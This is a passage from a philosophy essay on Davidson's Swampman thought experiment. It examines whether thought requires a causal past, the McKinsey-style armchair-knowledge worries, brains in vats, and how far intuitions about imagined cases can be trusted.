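McKinsey offers an example of a requirement that gives us no armchair knowledge. Following Saul Kripke, he holds that a human being could not have existed without his or her biological parents. So no human being could wonder whether God exists without having had parents. Nobody thinks we can therefore deduce from our own wondering that we had parents.

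The example fits Swampman well because Swampman has no parents. A woman who tried to use Kripke's principle to show that she was not a new swampman would first have to know that she was a human being and not an accidental copy of one, which is what she was trying to find out. If thought requires a past only in the way that being human requires parents, she cannot learn that she has a past by reflecting on her thinking either.

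McKinsey uses the example to argue that externalism is trivial if it is only the claim that thought depends on outside things in this way, since an internalist could agree. He thinks an externalist must claim that the dependence is logical or conceptual to say something controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brueckner replies that the claim that thoughts about water depend on something specifically to do with water is not trivial. Historical externalists can make a similar reply. Internalists accept that human thinkers have parents, but they deny that a thinker must have interacted with things in the past, so Davidson's claim is controversial whether or not it is a conceptual truth.

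Papineau can say that his premise is empirical, because he compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H2O. On his account, we learn that beliefs have a history of selection by studying creatures that have beliefs. The evidence for his theory includes the evolutionary history of those creatures, so nobody can use the theory to prove evolution by noticing that she is thinking, and a woman who seriously doubts that she has a past cannot use it to reassure herself.

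This is harder for Davidson to say. He does appeal to facts about how children learn words, and somebody who doubted that she had ever been a child could not use those. But his best argument is that nobody could have a mistaken thought without past dealings with things. That argument applies to any thinker, and if it works at all, it seems that a person could establish it by reflection alone, without observing children.

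### Dretske on knowing that one thinks

Dretske, himself a historical externalist, rejected the premise that both Chappell and the follower of Davidson accept. He held that introspection tells a person what she thinks but not that she thinks it. In his example, Clyde answers the telephone and hears his friend Harold say that he is going on vacation. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers like to call him and imitate Harold perfectly. Clyde is suspicious anyway, so he traces the call to a telephone that only Harold could have used. Clyde knows what Harold said because he heard it, but he needed the trace to know that it was Harold who said it. Similarly, Dretske suggests, a woman may know by introspection that it is peanuts she is thinking about, but need some other method to find out that she is thinking about them.

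Dretske supports this by comparing minds to instruments. If a gauge is a thermometer, we can see what temperature it represents by looking at the pointer. But we can't tell from the pointer that the gauge is a thermometer rather than an altimeter or a paperweight. To find that out, we have to know what its makers intended or how people use it. Dretske thinks memory has a similar limitation. He can remember having granola for breakfast, but he can't remember that the past is real. He calls claims of this second sort "limiting propositions", and is inclined to doubt that we know them. He also denies that we must know everything that we know to follow from what we know, so he thinks we can know what we had for breakfast even if we don't know that the past is real.

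This would certainly stop the swampman argument, because a person would need to investigate her history before she could be sure that she was thinking. She could not then use her thinking to establish her history. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske makes the same point about consciousness. He defines a "crock" as a rock that you see. There could be no crocks if you were unconscious, but a crock looks no different from any other rock, so looking at crocks won't show you that you are conscious. Dretske doesn't deny that people know they are conscious, and only asks how they know it.

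An example from Boghossian might lead to a similar view. Someone could argue that I know from the armchair that I have toothache, and that toothache requires teeth, so I know from the armchair that there are teeth. Boghossian answers that I know from the armchair only that I have a toothachey sort of pain. A toothless man might insist that he had toothache, and we would not have to believe him. Perhaps "thinking" is like "toothache", and I can tell by introspection only that something thoughtlike is going on.

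This is much harder to accept about thinking than about teeth. In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann describes a "basic Cartesian intuition", which most of us share, that we know directly what we think and that we have thoughts at all. Dretske's telephone example also differs importantly from the case of Swampman. If one of the jokers had called, Clyde would still have heard someone announce a vacation, but would have been wrong about who it was. Similarly, the toothless man has a pain to misdescribe and a belief about it. On Dretske's theory, a new swampman cannot even be wrong about whether it is thinking.

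Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege*, find a further difficulty in Dretske's view. Dretske holds that a woman knows what she thinks because she is aware of a proposition, such as that it is raining. He also holds that propositions provide no evidence that anyone thinks them, because they need not be true. But if the proposition provides no such evidence, it is hard to see how she could know from being aware of it that she thinks it is raining rather than snowing. So Dretske's reason for denying that we know by introspection that we think also threatens our knowledge of what we think.

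### Warrant that does not reach the conclusion

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright found another way to resist McKinsey's conclusion. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that Oscar has armchair warrant for both of his premises, but they deny that the argument gives him warrant for its conclusion. A warrant is roughly a good enough reason or entitlement to believe something. In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* (2003), Wright says that an argument transmits warrant if someone who has warrant for the premises can acquire warrant for the conclusion, perhaps for the first time, by seeing that it follows. An argument that begs the question does not transmit warrant, even though anyone with warrant for its premises also has warrant for its conclusion.

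Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, give the example of a zoologist with malaria who is in the Amazon basin to film a jaguar. He seems to see it on a sandbank and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen." Then he remembers his fever and wonders if he is hallucinating. He recalls a philosophical theory on which a thought of this kind must be about a real object, and concludes that since he is having such a thought, there must be a cat. This should not reassure him, because if he is hallucinating, he only seems to be having such a thought. Once he takes that possibility seriously, he loses his reason for accepting the premise that he is having one.

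They diagnose McKinsey's argument in the same way. Anyone who accepts externalism and takes seriously the possibility that she lives on Dry Earth can no longer rely on introspection to tell her that she has the concept of water. The diagnosis is persuasive in both cases because the person might be under an illusion. The feverish zoologist and the inhabitants of Dry Earth have plenty of thoughts and are wrong about one of them.

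Davidson's premise is that a new swampman has no thoughts at all. If a woman accepts this and wonders whether she is a new swampman, she should also wonder whether she is thinking. But wondering is thinking, so her doubt cannot take away her reason for believing that she thinks. Her case differs from that of the zoologist, whose doubt does take away his reason for believing that he is thinking about a cat.

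The argument still may not be a proof in Thorpe and Wright's sense. They say that a proof must be able to persuade someone who is justifiably open-minded about its conclusion and can see good reasons for its premises. Someone who already accepts Davidson's premise and notices that she is thinking cannot justifiably be open-minded about whether she is a new swampman. But suppose a student who has never heard of Davidson reads a story that makes her wonder whether lightning formed her a moment ago. She knows that she thinks, and a friend then explains why thought requires a past, and convinces her. She did not need to know anything about her past to know that she was thinking, so the argument seems to give her a reason she lacked before. The charge that warrant fails to transmit is therefore much weaker here than against Oscar's argument about water.

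Wright also offers an account of why Oscar can trust his judgements about his own thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account is that such judgements, like those based on perception, have warrant by default until some reasonable suspicion arises. Critics, including Jessica Brown, reply that Oscar must then also have a default warrant, not based on evidence, for believing that there is water. This is a problem because nobody was supposed to be able to have armchair warrant for that belief. The reply is less damaging when the belief is that one has a past, because nearly everyone takes this for granted without investigating it, and it would be strange to call them unreasonable.

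In *Replies*, Wright (2000) calls transmission failure a "worst-case" diagnosis of McKinsey's argument, needed only if an externalist premise strong enough for the argument could have non-empirical warrant, which he thinks uncertain. Davies, in *A principled solution to the problem of armchair knowledge*, treats the problem as a general one that arises whenever someone has armchair warrant for the premises of an obviously valid argument, but it is implausible that anyone could settle the conclusion from the armchair. One of his examples has a conclusion about the mind's internal organisation, so rejecting externalism would not remove every problem of this kind.

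### Accepting the conclusion

A follower of Davidson can also accept that reflection shows she has a past. Sarah Sawyer took a similar line about water in 1998, arguing that Oscar can find out by introspection and conceptual analysis that he lives in a world with water, or among people who have the concept of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later acknowledged that such an argument seems to answer the sceptic implausibly quickly. She has also said that the warrant it provides is modest and that other evidence can easily defeat it.

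The swampman argument has a more modest conclusion than Sawyer's. The woman cannot learn from it what she has dealt with, when, or for how long, and all her memories of childhood could still be false. Davidson had less reason than most philosophers to find the conclusion shocking, because he already thought that beliefs get their content from what usually causes them, and that most of a thinker's beliefs about the world must therefore be true. Anyone who accepts that on philosophical grounds has learned far more by reflection alone than the fact that she is not a new swampman.

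This seems the best course for Davidson, though it does not suit Millikan or Papineau, who can say instead that their theories rest on empirical evidence. However, readers who find it incredible that anyone could learn about the past in this way will, like Chappell, count the argument as evidence against Davidson's premise. Davidson can only answer that his reasons for the premise are stronger than their incredulity.

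### One chance in a thousand

A numerical example makes it easier to see where the disagreement lies. Suppose a woman starts by giving herself 1 chance in 1,000 of being a new swampman. This is absurdly high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. She then considers some evidence. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability that she is a new swampman is

(0.001 × s) ÷ (0.001 × s + 0.999 × p),

where s is the probability of the evidence if she is a new swampman, and p is its probability if she is an ordinary person.

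On the first reading, her evidence is that a voice in her head, or the corresponding activity in her brain, has just produced the words "I am thinking". A new swampman's brain would produce them just as reliably, so s and p are equal. If both are 1, the probability is 0.001 ÷ 1, so it stays at 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose her evidence is that she is thinking, and she is certain that Davidson is right. On his view a new swampman cannot think, so s is 0 while p is still 1, and the probability that she is a new swampman falls to zero.

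Both calculations are correct. The dispute is over what evidence she has. If her evidence includes whatever she knows, and she knows that she is thinking, then she has evidence that only a thinker could have. A sceptic will say that she may use only evidence she would share with a new swampman. But on Davidson's view a new swampman has no evidence to share, because only a thinker can treat anything as evidence. The sceptic's limit does apply to a bystander, who could hear the words "I am thinking" from her or from a new swampman, and who should stay at 1 in 1,000.

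Her starting point is odd, though, because she was already thinking when she gave herself 1 chance in 1,000 of being a new swampman. If she was certain of Davidson's premise at the time, she should have started at zero, and she only corrects an oversight when she notices that she is thinking. The calculation describes a real change of mind only if she comes to accept the premise later, as the student did.

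Few people are certain of Davidson's premise, and the result depends heavily on how confident they are. Suppose the woman thinks that the premise is as likely to be false as true, whether or not she is a new swampman, and that a new swampman would think if it were false. Then s is 0.5, and reflection lowers the probability that she is a new swampman by about half, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,999.

Suppose reliable witnesses then convince her that lightning formed her a moment ago. If she is still sure that she is thinking, she ought to conclude that Davidson was wrong. So unless she is certain of his premise, the argument gives her little reason to reject good evidence that she is new.

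### Brains in vats

In 1981 Putnam offered a similar argument that we have not always been brains in vats of nutrients, with a computer feeding us our experiences. He supposed that the machinery had arisen by "some kind of cosmic chance or coincidence", so that no scientist had designed it and nobody outside the vats had passed on any words. As Thorpe and Wright state the argument, if you had always been such a brain, you could not refer to brains in vats, because you would never have had any contact with brains or vats. But you can refer to them, so you have not always been one.

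Putnam allowed that the brain in the vat could have thoughts. Its word "tree" might refer to trees in the computer's image, or to the program features that produce them. This creates a difficulty that the swampman argument does not have. To use Putnam's argument, I need to know that my word "brain" refers to brains, and a critic can ask how I know this if I may be speaking the language of a brain in a vat. David Christensen and others reply that I don't need to know which language I am speaking, because the sentence "My word 'brain' refers to brains" is true in either one.

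A new swampman speaks no language, so this reply would not help someone worried about being one. She has to rely on the fact that she is thinking at all. Wright has said that Putnam's argument avoids the transmission problem because being a brain in a vat would produce different contents rather than "illusions of content". On Davidson's view a new swampman has no illusions of content either, but only because it has no contents at all.

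Thomas Nagel thought Putnam's argument did little to answer scepticism. If a brain in a vat lacks the concepts to think the truth about its situation, then I should worry that I lack the concepts to think the truth about mine. The same worry does not arise about being a new swampman, because a new swampman would have no concepts and so could not worry. But a creature that had only recently begun to think might have very few concepts, and could wonder, as Nagel does, which concepts it lacked.

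Putnam came to describe the sceptic's talk of brains, computers and chemicals as "simply stolen from our world picture". On this reading, his argument starts from what we already believe about brains and words, and shows that, given those beliefs, we cannot make sense of the suggestion that we have always been in vats. Davidson's follower could say the same about talk of lightning, swamps and replicas. Her argument would then show that the worry that she is a new swampman does not fit her other beliefs, though it would not persuade someone who had set all those beliefs aside.

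Both arguments depend on whether the creature has interacted with the world in the right way, so neither rules out every case of its kind. They exclude only brains that have been in vats for too long and swampmen that have not existed for long enough. If surgeons moved a woman's brain to a vat last night, her word "tree" still means tree, because she spent years among trees, and she can truly think that she may be a brain in a vat. If lightning formed Swampman ten years ago, it has lived among houses and friends since then, and on Davidson's view it can think about its origins.

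So a woman who gives herself 1 chance in 1,000 of being a swampman formed ten years ago should keep that estimate after noticing that she thinks, even if she is certain that Davidson is right. Ordinary records would not help her much either. Swampman took over Davidson's house and friends, so Davidson's birth certificate, school photographs and friends' memories would seem to confirm that Swampman was born in the usual way.

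According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers say we can dismiss the possibility that we were recently moved to a vat because we know surgeons cannot yet do it. Christensen thinks this possibility is as troubling as Putnam's original one. A woman can similarly use what she knows about lightning and trees to dismiss the idea that she is a swampman who formed years ago. Her knowledge gives her a good reason, and probably the only one she needs. But a swampman who formed ten years ago could have read the same chemistry books, reasoned in the same way, and been wrong.

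## Thought experiments about one's own mind and how far to trust them

Davidson almost invites his readers to put themselves in Swampman's place by telling the story in the first person. Lightning destroys "my body", and "my replica" goes off to meet "my friends". A reader can judge the replica from outside, as she would judge a stranger. She can also imagine being the replica and seeing the swamp through its eyes, or suppose that she actually is a swampman, formed by lightning a moment ago. Readers can easily slide from one of these to another without noticing, which makes the story look like better evidence against Davidson than it is.

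### Judging, imagining and supposing

Davidson tells the story in the first person but judges the replica from outside. His narrator keeps describing events after his own body has disintegrated, and only he knows about the lightning. The argument would be the same if the story were about a neighbour. Millikan told hers about the reader's double, which she nicknamed "Doppleyou", and she too considered what the double lacked, not how things would look to it.

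A reader who judges from outside can consider Swampman's body, behavior and origin. She may still disagree with Davidson, perhaps because she thinks Swampman's lack of a past is irrelevant, but their disagreement is at least about Swampman.

Imagining being Swampman is a risky way to judge whether he has thoughts. If a reader imagines seeing the swamp, remembering the way home and wanting dry socks, it will naturally seem to her that Swampman has thoughts, because she has supplied them herself. Similarly, a man who imagines his own funeral may picture himself seeing the mourners, but this doesn't show that the dead can see, because it is the living man who is imagining the scene.

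People learn things by imagining someone else's situation from the inside. A novelist who imagines being a sailor in a storm may realise that the sailor would worry about the mast and not about getting wet. But she already knows that sailors have thoughts and is using her imagination to work out which ones, whereas the question about Swampman is whether it has any thoughts at all.

A reader might try to imagine being Swampman without attributing her own thoughts to it. If experience depends only on the present brain, as Block thinks, she could imagine its sensations, such as cold, the smell of mud and a patch of brown. But she would have to see the brown without taking it for a tree, feel cold without wishing it would stop, and hear words in her head as if they belonged to a language she did not know. Few people could do this for long. Anyone who managed it would have imagined a creature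 with sensations but no thoughts, which is compatible with everything Davidson says.

Supposing that one actually is a new swampman raises another problem, because on Davidson's view a new swampman cannot suppose anything. In most sceptical stories, the victim can still suppose that the story is true. A woman who is dreaming, or whom Descartes's demon is deceiving, can suppose that she is dreaming or deceived. But if lightning formed her a moment ago and she says to herself "Suppose that lightning formed me a moment ago", her words mean nothing and she has supposed nothing. So if she has managed to suppose it, it is false.

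This does not make the supposition contradictory. Nobody can correctly think "I am in a dreamless sleep", but people are in dreamless sleep every night, and others can correctly say so. Similarly, a bystander could point at a new swampman and correctly say that lightning had just formed it. But if Davidson is right, nobody can learn what a new swampman's mind is like by supposing that they are one and noticing what they think.

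Readers' certainty that they are thinking does not show that a new swampman can think, though many will still want to argue that if they were new swampmen, they would be thinking all this anyway. The argument is tempting because something close to it is true. If a woman learned that lightning had formed her a moment ago, and remained sure that she was thinking, she ought to conclude that Davidson was wrong. But what she should conclude if she learns a surprising fact is different from what would have happened if things had gone otherwise. Because *Hamlet* exists, we know that if Shakespeare did not write it, somebody else did, but it does not follow that somebody else would have written it if he had not. The woman takes her thinking for granted as we take the play's existence for granted, so it does not follow that if lightning had formed a replica of her, the replica would have thought.

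### Relying on a concept without knowing what fixes it

Judging Swampman from outside is also difficult. A philosopher who describes a case and asks whether the creature thinks relies on the reader's grasp of the concept of thinking. The reader's answer is supposed to help show what thinking requires, even though she has never met such a case and does no research.

Externalism seems to give us a reason to distrust this method. Burge denied that what goes on in a person, or what "is accessible to him simply by careful reflection", fixes the content of his thoughts. If reflection does not reveal everything that the content of our concepts depends on, it is unclear why reflecting on the concept of thinking should reveal that thinking depends on the past. An externalist who argues from Swampman seems to need the kind of insight into her own concepts that, by her own conclusion, she lacks.

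She can reply that people can apply a concept correctly without knowing what gives it its content. A man can pick out his sister in a crowded station without being able to say which features he goes by. Putnam's example requires only this ability. In 1750 Oscar1 did not know that water was H2O. But if someone had told him that the liquid in a certain lake looked like water but was a different substance, he could have said that it was not water. The person describing the case supplies the hidden facts, and Oscar1 only has to say whether the word applies. He could not have worked out by reflection alone which substance filled the lakes at home.

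This reply removes the apparent contradiction but does not show that anyone's verdict on Swampman is reliable. Davidson tells his readers all the relevant facts about Swampman's body, behaviour and past. If grasping the concept were enough to judge the case, competent people should agree, as most philosophers do about the two Oscars. But Jerry Fodor thought the unbiased intuition was that Swampman thinks many of the things Davidson thought, such as that water is wet. Davidson did not see how it could think anything, and Ludwig found that we have no intuition either way.

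Millikan suggests a reason for this disagreement. When a man thinks about his wife in the ordinary way, he has ancestors shaped by natural selection, a history of dealing with her, a suitably connected brain, and dispositions to respond to her and to few other things. These normally occur together, so we have never had to settle which of them matter to our use of the word "thinks". When a story removes some of them, a reader may have to choose how to use the word, and may mistake that choice for a discovery. To avoid this, Millikan appeals to real kinds instead of usage.

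Millikan also describes an intuition that people later abandoned. In the nineteenth century, people resisted the idea of thought without awareness, partly because it seemed contradictory. She thinks this objection was mistaken, because if something is like thought in every other way that matters to us, we have no good reason not to call it thought. A critic of Davidson could say the same about thought without a past, but Millikan would answer that the past is one of the things that matter.

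Davidson's account of how words get their meaning does not by itself show that Swampman cannot think. He held that someone who learned "dog" among cogs, creatures that only look like dogs, has a word that applies only to cogs. By the same reasoning, "thinks" might apply only to creatures with pasts, because we learned it among people who had pasts. But those people also had parents and lived on Earth, and nobody concludes that a Martian could not think. To use the comparison with cogs, Davidson would first have to show that having a past is part of what makes something a thinker, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

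### Davidson's reservations and regret

Davidson did not want externalism to depend on his readers' reactions to imaginary cases, and he said in the 1987 essay that his arguments for it did not need such cases. Burge had claimed that someone brought up in surroundings without aluminium could not have thoughts about aluminium, and Davidson said in a footnote that it was "by no means obvious" that one needs an imaginary case to show this.

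Yet three pages later Davidson says that Swampman shows "more directly" than Putnam's and Burge's cases that physically similar people can differ in what they think. The two remarks are consistent if the story illustrates a consequence of his view and other arguments support the view itself. But then Swampman shows that such people can differ in thought only to someone who already accepts that thought requires a past.

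Davidson was also unimpressed by appeals to what ordinary people would say. He thought Burge's argument about arthritis rested on a conviction about how anyone "unspoiled by philosophy" would report the patient's beliefs, and that even if Burge was right about those reports, they would not prove his claim. Such reports depend on vast assumptions about what people have in common, some of which may be false. By this standard, it matters little that Swampman's friends would say it remembered them. They assume they have met it before, and might well say something else if they learned about the lightning.

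Davidson later regretted the Swampman story. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* reports that he "apparently expressed regret" about it, and cites page 124 of Kathrin Glüer's 2011 introduction to his work. Borgoni and Souza (2009), in *Davidson's Externalisms*, quote Davidson's reply to the philosopher A. C. Genova, published in 1999. The reply is about another of Davidson's inventions, an omniscient interpreter who uses complete knowledge of the world to work out what a speaker believes. Davidson had argued that such an interpreter would have to find the speaker mostly right, and that the speaker would therefore be mostly right. In the reply, he agrees that this does not advance his case and writes, "As with Swampman, I regret these sorties into science fiction". If the case can be made with an omniscient interpreter, he says, "it can be made without and better".

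In this passage Davidson regrets a way of arguing, but he does not say that Swampman could think after all, and he mentions Swampman only in passing. Borgoni and Souza extend his last remark to Swampman and conclude that the case for externalism, too, is better without it. This fits what Davidson wrote in 1987 and how he argued in "Externalisms", where he relies mainly on ordinary examples, including an African bird that leads people to beehives and gets a share of the honey. He still invents some details in that paper, but he uses no scenario like Swampman's creation by lightning.

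Borgoni and Souza suggest that Davidson may have had a deeper reason for regretting the Swampman story. His principle of charity implies that we could not recognise a creature as a speaker and also find its beliefs radically different from ours. But everyone interprets Swampman successfully, as far as they can tell, although it has no beliefs to share with them. Borgoni and Souza think that this conflicts with Davidson's argument, and that he reversed the order of his reasoning after he came to regret the story. On their reading, he started from the fact that people with minds know things about the world and inferred that they had learned their language through causal interaction with the world, rather than first asking whether a creature has the right past to be credited with a mind.

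A single expression of regret is weak evidence for this change, and the change would not give Swampman a mind. If we can infer a suitable past from the fact that a creature has a mind, then a creature without such a past has no mind. Davidson would have to change his theory to avoid this conclusion, even if he stopped using the thought experiment.

### Dennett's cow-shark

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nobody should worry about Swampman's mind. He contributed "Cow-Sharks, Magnets, and Swampman" to the 1996 symposium, and had already attacked cases of this kind in *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994). If a cow gave birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, would it be a shark? Dennett says a biologist would charitably take the question for a laboured joke. He also considers whether water would be ice if a demon turned it solid at room temperature by smiling at it, and thinks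 the question is too silly to deserve an answer.

Dennett puts Swampman in the same class as Blockheads, imaginary machines that hold sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a vast table. He thinks such cases matter only to philosophers who want an account of thought that holds in every logically possible world, including worlds with different laws of nature. They want this because they think nothing less would reveal the essence of thought. Dennett does not believe in essences of this sort, so he is content with an account that holds in worlds with our laws.

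This is a good defence of modest theories. An imaginary prime minister of twenty is no objection to the claim that every prime minister so far has been over thirty. But someone who claims that a prime minister has to be over thirty must explain what rules out the younger one, however unlikely her election is. Davidson makes the stronger kind of claim when he writes that all thought and language "must have a foundation" in direct historical connections with things. A creature without these connections is therefore a fair test of his claim, even if it is far-fetched. Papineau can dismiss such a creature as far-fetched because he claims only to have discovered what beliefs are in the actual world.

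Swampman also differs from the demon's ice, which would break the laws of nature by freezing at a smile. An accidental replica would apparently need only extraordinary luck, so even someone who cares only about worlds with our laws may have to decide what to say about Swampman.

Dennett's complaint is stronger when we ask what would count as the result of the test. Someone can check a prediction of high water at noon by going to the harbour, but no one can check whether Swampman thinks by looking, because Davidson and his critics agree about everything an observer could find. A reader can learn from the story what Davidson's theory commits him to, and she may reasonably find that unacceptable. But her verdict is not an observation, and she has to weigh it against his arguments.

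In the introduction to his 2001 collection, Davidson says that his reasons for connecting thought closely with language are nothing like a proof, and depend partly on what he thinks we know about "creatures like us". This is a sensible way to argue about people, but it is less clear that it can establish what must be true of every thinker, including one with an origin as strange as Swampman's.

In *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, Richmond defends the use of Swampman in the philosophy of science. In reply to Millikan's argument about real kinds, Richmond argues that a fantastical case can illustrate how scientists reason even if it is not an example of a scientific kind.

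Suppose a psychologist explains how Davidson picked up a cup by saying that his visual system represented where it was. We can ask whether she would need a different explanation for Swampman. If not, her explanation seems to make no use of Davidson's past, and we can learn this whether or not a swampman could exist. A historical externalist can answer that she relied on his past when she called the state of his visual system a representation. The disagreement is then about what psychologists mean by "representation", which we can investigate by looking at what psychologists do.

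### What readers add to the story

Readers may also disagree because they are imagining different things. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) repeat the philosopher Timothy Williamson's complaint that thought experiments are coarse descriptions and that readers fill in the details with imaginations often already shaped by their theories. Davidson says that Swampman "seems to recognize" his friends. One reader pictures a man who is pleased to be home, another pictures a very good automaton, and each finds that the story supports what she already believed.

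*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* rejects the story on grounds of time and place, and also blames the habit of reducing a situation to a simple and lurid model. It recommends the detailed scenarios of films and literature, or imaginary cases designed to fail on inspection. But more detail might not help here. A novelist describing Swampman's first evening could tell us what it was thinking, which would assume that Davidson is wrong, or describe only what it did, which would take the question no further than Davidson did.

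Oved and colleagues would rather build simulations. In one example, two virtual toddlers hear coyotes outside their granny's house at night, and each creates a mental file for the unknown kind of animal. The researchers can inspect each file and trace what caused it, so they have to specify what a storyteller could leave vague. They could also create a new toddler that had the same files but had never heard a coyote. They would know exactly how the toddlers' pasts differed, as Davidson's readers already do for him and Swampman, but they would still have to decide whether the new toddler's file was about coyotes.

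Oved and colleagues hold that a thinker must treat its sensory states as coming from an outside world and try to explain them with a model of that world, but need not be causally connected to one. Swampman's brain would presumably do this from its first minute, so on their view it would already be thinking then. A simulation would make this disagreement with Davidson more precise, but would not show who was right.

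### Explaining the intuition that Swampman thinks

If we knew why so many people feel that Swampman has a mind, we could better judge whether to trust the feeling. Lalor attributed it to the rule that whatever looks and quacks like a duck is a duck, which works only in ordinary conditions. Philosophers who appeal to intuitions about Swampman have usually relied on their own. A useful survey of other people would have to ask separately whether Swampman remembers, means anything and thinks, because someone who rightly says that it cannot remember Davidson's house might keep answering "no" out of habit. It would also have to check that people accepted Swampman's likeness to Davidson as a coincidence and did not regard Swampman as Davidson put back together. The answers would be good evidence of how people use the word "thinks", but they would not settle what thinking requires, just as a survey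 in 1750 could not have settled what water was made of.

Boyce and Moon (*In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, 2016) try to explain the related intuition that Swampman knows things. They assume that Swampman has beliefs and ask whether these beliefs have warrant, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Proper functionalists hold that a belief has warrant only if it comes from faculties that are working properly according to a good design aimed at truth, which may come from natural selection or from a designer. In 1993 the philosopher Ernest Sosa used Swampman against this theory. Swampman's faculties have no such design, yet it seems Swampman could have knowledge soon after coming into existence, if not immediately.

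To explain this reaction, Boyce and Moon look at how philosophers have described similar creatures. James Taylor says that his accidental creature, Theodore, "acquires beliefs as others do". Laurence Bonjour's Frank, whose faculties came about by chance, may think just as the rest of us do. Boyce and Moon infer that readers rely on the principle that if one person's belief has warrant, and someone else forms the same belief in the same way and in similar surroundings, the second person's belief has warrant too.

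Michael Bergmann suggested that people credit Swampman with justified beliefs only when they think of its faculties as working properly. In reply, Boyce and Moon ask readers to convince themselves that nothing in Swampman has a proper function, not even its heart, and then to imagine it holding conversations and writing philosophy papers. They find that Swampman still seems to know things, and conclude that Bergmann is wrong, but they acknowledge that some readers may not share their reaction.

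They then use cognitive science to argue that the principle is false. People form some beliefs in response to experience without first learning that the two go together, and other creatures could have different responses built in. Bergmann imagines a species whose members, when they grasp a billiard ball, have the experience we have when we smell a meadow of flowers. They automatically believe they are holding something small, hard and round, and for them this is a good response.

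Now suppose that a brain injury makes a man respond to a billiard ball exactly as they do, so that he forms the same belief in the same way and in the same surroundings. It is tempting to say that he does not know there is a ball in his hand. Boyce and Moon's own counterexample also compares two creatures, Billy and Zork, and they expect readers to judge that Billy lacks knowledge that Zork has. If that judgment is right, the principle is false, and the feeling that Swampman knows things loses its main support. Boyce and Moon do not argue directly that Swampman knows nothing.

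Their argument does not show whether Swampman has beliefs, but a similar principle may lie behind the feeling that it does. The principle is that two creatures believe the same things if their brains are working in the same way in similar surroundings. Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth is a good counterexample. He and a native may have brains in the same condition and glasses of the same liquid in front of them, yet most externalists would say that Oscar believes his glass contains water, while the native believes his contains twater. Anyone who agrees has to reject the principle, and with it one natural reason for thinking that Swampman believes what Davidson would have believed. But Oscar and the native both have beliefs, so the example gives no reason to deny that Swampman has some too.
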